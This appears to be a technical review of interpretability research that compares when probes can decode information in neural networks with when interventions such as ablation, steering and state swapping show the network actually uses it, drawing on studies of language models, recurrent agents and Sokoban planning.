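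*Why2Speak* (2026) probes a model that decides whether to intervene or abstain, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, linear probes at the end of the prompt predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, close to the 0.631 available from the text alone. After the reasoning, the AUROC was 0.976. With reasoning off, it was 0.997 at the end of the prompt. The paper takes this as evidence that the decision forms during reasoning when reasoning is on, and by the end of the prompt when it is off. But with reasoning off, the decision is also the next thing the model writes, which could explain the high AUROC.

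Model size and family also affect when the answer becomes decodable. Boppana and colleagues found that the final answer was decodable earlier in larger versions of DeepSeek-R1, probably because larger models can answer more of the questions without reasoning. That comparison includes the probes whose training was unstable. The versions between 7 and 32 billion parameters also had similar curves, so the trend comes mainly from the smallest and largest models.

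On DecisionDepth, the next mention was far easier to decode than the final answer, but on MMLU the order reversed. In an exploratory run over 532 MMLU questions, the final answer's gain over its baseline exceeded the next mention's by 0.356 at layer 19. At a deeper layer the average difference was only 0.108, but one of the three probes in that average had failed to train properly. The reversal is still unexplained. The choice of model alone is unlikely to account for it, because Qwen3.5-4B showed both orders. Han and colleagues also changed the probe, the positions, the prompt, the thinking mode and the definition of the next mention between the two tasks.

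The probe and the positions are plausible causes. A probe on the single token before a name reads the position where the next word is easiest to decode. A probe that pools the whole prefix can pick up the final answer from any earlier token, and it benefits because its target never changes within a trace. Testing this would require running both kinds of probe on both tasks at the same positions, and showing that each probe trains and can find a planted signal. No such comparison exists yet, and Boppana and colleagues did not fit a next-mention target for DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS. Han and colleagues also swapped activations between positions, but that experiment tests what the network uses, which even a complete set of probe comparisons could not determine.

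## Whether the network uses what the probe can read

$Z$ need not affect behaviour at the step where it becomes decodable. A network that sees a cue at step 1 and needs it at step 50 may keep the cue decodable throughout but use it only at the end, or never. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a language model had to pick the right value from about 50 candidates. When it picked the wrong one, a linear probe on its final layer still found the right value 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for guessing.

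A network can also use information that probes barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping activations at the objects' positions changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count well at those positions, but swapping activations there did not affect the prediction.

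### Removing, adding and swapping

To test for use, the experimenter changes the hidden state at a chosen step and watches what the network does next. The removal test deletes the direction that the probe reads:

$$h_t\leftarrow h_t-(h_t\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

where $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. The probe's weighted sum is now the same for every sequence. If behaviour suffers, the network needed something that lay along this direction. *Before the Choice* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues (2021) with using controlled removal to distinguish information that a network uses from information that is merely decodable.

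The addition test pushes the state towards class A by setting $h_t\leftarrow h_t+\alpha w_A$, where $w_A$ is the probe's vector for that class and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the output moves towards A, later computation responds to this direction. That doesn't prove that the network relies on the direction when left alone, since a large enough push may produce states that never occur naturally.

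In a swap, the experimenter replaces $h_t$ with the hidden state of a donor sequence that has a different $Z$. If the output then follows the donor's, the swapped state was sufficient to cause the change, but the swap also brought in every other difference between the two states. In a recurrent network whose only memory is $h_t$, replacing the whole state necessarily makes the network continue as if it had read the donor's sequence, so the result isn't evidence that the network uses $Z$ in particular.

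Swapping part of the state is more informative. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) examines agents that typically need about 250 steps to settle into good behaviour. Starting them with a hidden state from a settled run cut this to about 50. It stayed there when only the directions picked out by a correlation analysis kept their values and the rest were random.

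All three tests need controls, such as random directions, noise of the same size, or a donor with the same $Z$. The experimenter also has to choose when to measure the effect. Suppose the network in the running example stores the ideal log-odds of A and predicts the next symbol from them. After it reads b a b a, the experimenter replaces its state with one from a sequence whose fourth symbol was b. The network's probability for another a drops from 0.742 to 0.421. If the remaining symbols then arrive as before (a b a a), the probability after step 8 is 0.742, compared with 0.796 without the swap. The effect shrinks from 0.32 immediately after the swap to 0.05 four steps later, because by then the later symbols have given strong evidence about $Z$.

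### Interventions that miss

If removing the probe's direction has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the network ignores $Z$, because the network may read $Z$ along a different direction. Suppose $Z$ is $+1$ or $-1$, one activation holds $Z+n$, and another holds only the noise $n$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $Z$ exactly, so the best probe has weights 1 and −1. Removing that direction turns both activations into $Z/2+n$, so the first still carries $Z$ at half strength and the second now carries it too. If the noise is small, a later layer that reads the first activation will work much as before.

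A simple check is to fit a new probe after the removal. If the new probe can still decode $Z$, the state still contains information about $Z$. The experimenter can repeat the removal until new probes fail, but each round takes more out of the state, so the control should remove the same number of random directions.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, ran this kind of control on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recurrent network with 27 million parameters that refines its solution to a puzzle over 16 steps. At the last step, linear probes were about 88 per cent accurate at detecting whether a cell broke a Sudoku rule. Removing the probes' directions did about as little damage as removing random ones. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the network doesn't depend on these directions in particular. It may still depend on the information if other directions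 also carry it.

A removal can also target the wrong part of the network. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, where each closing bracket has to match the most recent open one. On the harder versions of the task, probes could decode how deeply nested each position was with a correlation of 0.67, but removing the direction they used did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by 1.4.

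Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that determine attention and found that depth and distance helped direct attention to the right bracket. The removal had not revealed this use, so its result alone might suggest that the model does not use depth.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a language model's activations into many sparse features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the output substantially more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe.

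Swaps are open to similar errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the swapped variable may not be the only cause even if the swap succeeds, and may still be relevant if it fails. A probe's failure to decode a variable also doesn't show that the network doesn't use it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Subhnil et al., 2026) tests vectors that make a model perform a task. It reports that in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vectors steered the output although three different readers failed to decode the answer.

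### Steering a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of its rules. The agent has three layers and updates its state three times before each move. Each update is called a "tick". Each layer's state has 32 activations for every square of the 8 × 8 board.

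For each square, one linear probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both could also output "never". The probes had only 160 parameters each and did far better than probes on the raw board. When the agent had to stand still for five moves before starting, the probes' scores rose over the 15 extra ticks, although the board had not changed.

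Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plan. They used 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route and a direction vector to the square where the long route began. They counted an intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

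| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random vectors had the same length as the probe vectors and still succeeded about 30 per cent of the time in most cases, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it. Their success rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 points for the agent's route. The difference is clearest for boxes in layer 3, where the probe vectors succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent for the random vectors. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probes also decoded a new plan along the long route after the intervention, so the agent seems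 to have replanned.

This is good evidence that the agent acts on what the probes read. It doesn't show when the effect begins, because the intervention added the "never" vectors again at every step. Adding them at only one tick, and repeating the experiment for each tick, would show when the plan starts to control the moves.

### Task identity everywhere, a usable task at the colon

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. After "Q: true A: false" and a few more such pairs, a model answers new questions with antonyms. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) asked at what point in such a prompt the task becomes decodable, and at what point the model has a representation of it that can drive an answer. They tested three Gemma models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, on 14 simple tasks.

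For the first question, they trained linear probes to identify which of the 14 tasks a prompt used, based on the hidden states of the tokens that every prompt shares: "Q", "A", the colons and the line break. Once the prompt contained one full example, the probes were almost perfect at all of these tokens. Accuracy stayed high among nine tasks with a shared vocabulary, so the probes did not depend only on different tasks using different words.

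To answer the second question, they copied the hidden state at the last colon of a prompt with eight examples, just before the answer, into the last colon of a prompt with no examples. They had replaced the real question in the first prompt with a dummy, so the copied state could not contain the answer. For 12 of the 14 tasks, all but two counting tasks, the model then performed fairly well, and states from prompts with more examples worked better. Even with 32 examples, the copied state recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples themselves gave.

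When Li, Campbell and colleagues copied the state of any other shared token onto the matching token, accuracy was close to zero for most tasks. The causal-effect curve is therefore near zero except for a peak just before each answer, while the decodability curve is high and flat.

Tasks with several parts show the same timing. When a prompt asked for an antonym and then a company name, for example, the state at the colon produced only the first answer. The second part became transferable at the comma before its answer. Copying the state from the matching comma gave the right next word in 30 to 46 per cent of cases for the Gemma models, while copying the colon's state into the comma did so in less than 1 per cent.

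The other tokens also hold some task information that the model can use. When the researchers copied the state of the colon after "Q" into the last colon, where the model would use it, this partly restored some tasks. A probe trained only on the other tokens also identified the task at the last colon, perfectly for most tasks and with 75 per cent accuracy for tasks that rearrange lists. The representations at the last colon and at the other tokens evidently overlap, and their position determines much of how the model uses them.

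### The next name and the final answer

Han and colleagues found it much easier to decode the candidate a model was about to name than its final answer. To investigate what each signal does, they first steered Qwen3.5-4B, pushing its layer-20 states in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for another candidate. Each push was 0.4 times as long as the state vector.

Before interpreting the result, Han and colleagues tested the method where it should have worked, by pushing towards a different candidate at the position where the model writes its answer. The answer changed in none of 400 cases, although the push did affect the network elsewhere, changing the next word in 20 of 400 cases. A method that can't change the answer even at the position where the model writes it can't show that an earlier state has no influence on the answer, so they drew no conclusion.

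They then took the whole state from another point in the same text and swapped it in at the token before the model named candidate B.

| Donor state | Next name becomes the donor's | Next name stays B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.998 |
| Before the name of another candidate | 0.700 | 0.277 |
| From a random position | 0.086 | 0.524 |
| Before another mention of B | 0.006 | 0.982 |
| Noise of the same size | 0.003 | 0.990 |

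The controls show that the candidate's identity matters. But a random donor also stopped the model from naming B in almost half the cases, so part of the drop from 0.998 to 0.277 comes from disruption.

The final answer changed in 0.005 of the swapped cases, compared with 0.003 without a swap, or about two problems versus one out of 397. Han and colleagues give several reasons for caution about inferring from this that the model's decision lies elsewhere. They designed the swap after the steering had failed, and they call it exploratory. They had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none. The state just before a name has to contain whatever the later layers need to write that name, so success in changing the name was close to expected.

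The clues and all the earlier reasoning were still in the cache, so the model could work out the right answer after naming the wrong candidate once. The swap therefore doesn't show whether the swapped state held any part of the decision.

### Available early, stable late

Some models reason in a fixed number of hidden states instead of words. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared the point at which the answer becomes available in such models with the steps it still depends on. They studied CODI, the training method behind the models Liang and Pan probed, and Coconut, which feeds the model's last hidden state back in as its next input. Each model had six latent steps and was built on one of three language models, the largest with four billion parameters.

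To measure availability, they stopped the model after step $k$, made it answer, and counted the questions it had answered correctly at step $k$ or earlier. On common-sense questions, this count rose within the first few steps and then levelled off. On school mathematics problems, it often kept rising until step 6.

To measure dependence, they ran all six steps but set the state at one step to zero, then recorded the flip rate, the share of final answers that changed in either direction. The flip rate reached 0.1 to 0.2 or more for several models on mathematics, mostly stayed below 0.1 on common sense, and was often highest at a middle step. Replacing the state with an average or adding noise to it gave a similar pattern across steps.

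Li, Bai and colleagues conclude that an answer can be available before it is stable. Later steps may protect it or settle the choice between alternatives. An experimenter who assumes the network decides when the answer first becomes readable would miss what these later steps do.

However, their measure of availability makes answers seem available earlier than they are. It counts a question as solved from the first correct answer, even if the model's next answer is wrong. With five options, a model that guessed independently at random at each of six steps would be right at least once on 74 per cent of questions. Real answers at successive steps are far from independent, so the inflation is smaller, but plotting accuracy at each step would avoid it.

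A further test used yes/no questions on which repeated runs of the same model disagreed. The score was the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, so it is high when both remain possible. One answer dominated the model's own output probabilities from early on, but a probe on the hidden state gave both answers substantial probability until the last step, when the score dropped sharply. Li, Bai and colleagues interpret this as early bias in the output and late commitment in the representation. But they trained the probe on equal numbers of both answers, so a probe that can't yet read the answer would give each a probability near 0.5, which produces the highest possible score. The late drop may therefore mark the step at which the probe can first read the answer.

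### A second curve

An experimenter can plot causal effect against time step next to decodability. For swaps, a suitable measure is

$$E(t)=P(\text{output follows donor}\mid\text{swap at }t)-P(\text{output follows donor}\mid\text{control swap at }t)$$

with the output measured at the same later point for every $t$. If the effect may show up at different times, each intervention step needs several measurement steps. Li, Bai and colleagues recorded such a table by disturbing step $t$ and measuring how far the model's answer probabilities shifted at each later step $s$. In latent reasoning, the largest effects often skipped over neighbouring steps, whereas in written reasoning they mostly passed from one step to the next.

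The second curve can distinguish between states that a probe decodes about equally well. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has a high-level state and a low-level state, which it updates more often. On mazes, probes on either state at the last step could predict whether the model's path was valid, with accuracies of 95.7 and 92.1 per cent. Rodrigues and Kang then swapped in states from other mazes. Low-level swaps reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from step 4 onwards. High-level swaps had almost no effect until the final step, when they reduced the share by 26 points.

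Changes in an effect across timesteps also need careful interpretation. On Sudoku, setting the high-level state to zero at the first step lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, while doing so at the last step lowered it by 26.0. Part of this difference may arise because a network disrupted at the first step has 15 more steps to repair its solution. Rodrigues and Kang also stopped the state from updating after a given step. Freezing it after the first step lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, but freezing it midway through the run had little effect. The solution was therefore nearly complete by then, even though zeroing the state lowered accuracy most at the end.

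In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what probes could decode at different positions in rhyming couplets with what affected the rhyme. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, linear probes at the line break after the first line could predict the last word of the second. Swapping in a line-break state from a couplet with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 63 per cent of samples at the best layer in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. In those two models, swaps at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme at every layer, so both apparently took the rhyme from that word each time. The estimate for Gemma rests on only five pairs of prompts, with a 95 per cent interval of 48 to 78 per cent, but the difference between Gemma and the other two models is much larger than this uncertainty.

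### When information is spread over positions

An effect curve made by changing one position at a time can be flat even when the network depends on the information, because a transformer can read the same information from several positions. For example, if five examples in a prompt all indicate the same task, changing one leaves four that still indicate the original task.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of each of eight simple tasks. A probe at the last token of the examples identified the task with 100 per cent accuracy. They replaced that token's state with its average from prompts for another task, at each of the 28 layers in turn, but the model never switched tasks. Erasing the state didn't reduce the model's accuracy.

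They then replaced the states of all the example answers together. At layer 8, this switched the model from repeating a word to writing it in capitals in 94 per cent of 50 cases. Replacing the example questions instead had no effect. The model never switched when they replaced one to three answer positions, but it switched in 10 per cent of cases with ten positions and in 90 per cent with all of them. A search that tried positions singly or in pairs would therefore have missed the effect.

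Across all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, the transfer succeeded 16.7 per cent of the time on average, and only seven pairs reached 50 per cent. Changing the format of the answer, for instance by adding a full stop after the word in capitals, stopped the transfer completely. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the example answers carry a template for the output more than an abstract task.

Two differences in setup could explain why Li, Campbell and colleagues transferred tasks with a single position, which seems to contradict this result. They copied the state at the colon just before the answer, where the model has already gathered what it needs, and Cheng and Zhang's single-position swaps did not include that token. Li, Campbell and colleagues also used a recipient prompt with no examples to compete with the copied state, whereas Cheng and Zhang's still contained examples of the original task. Running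 both kinds of swap at both positions would separate these explanations.
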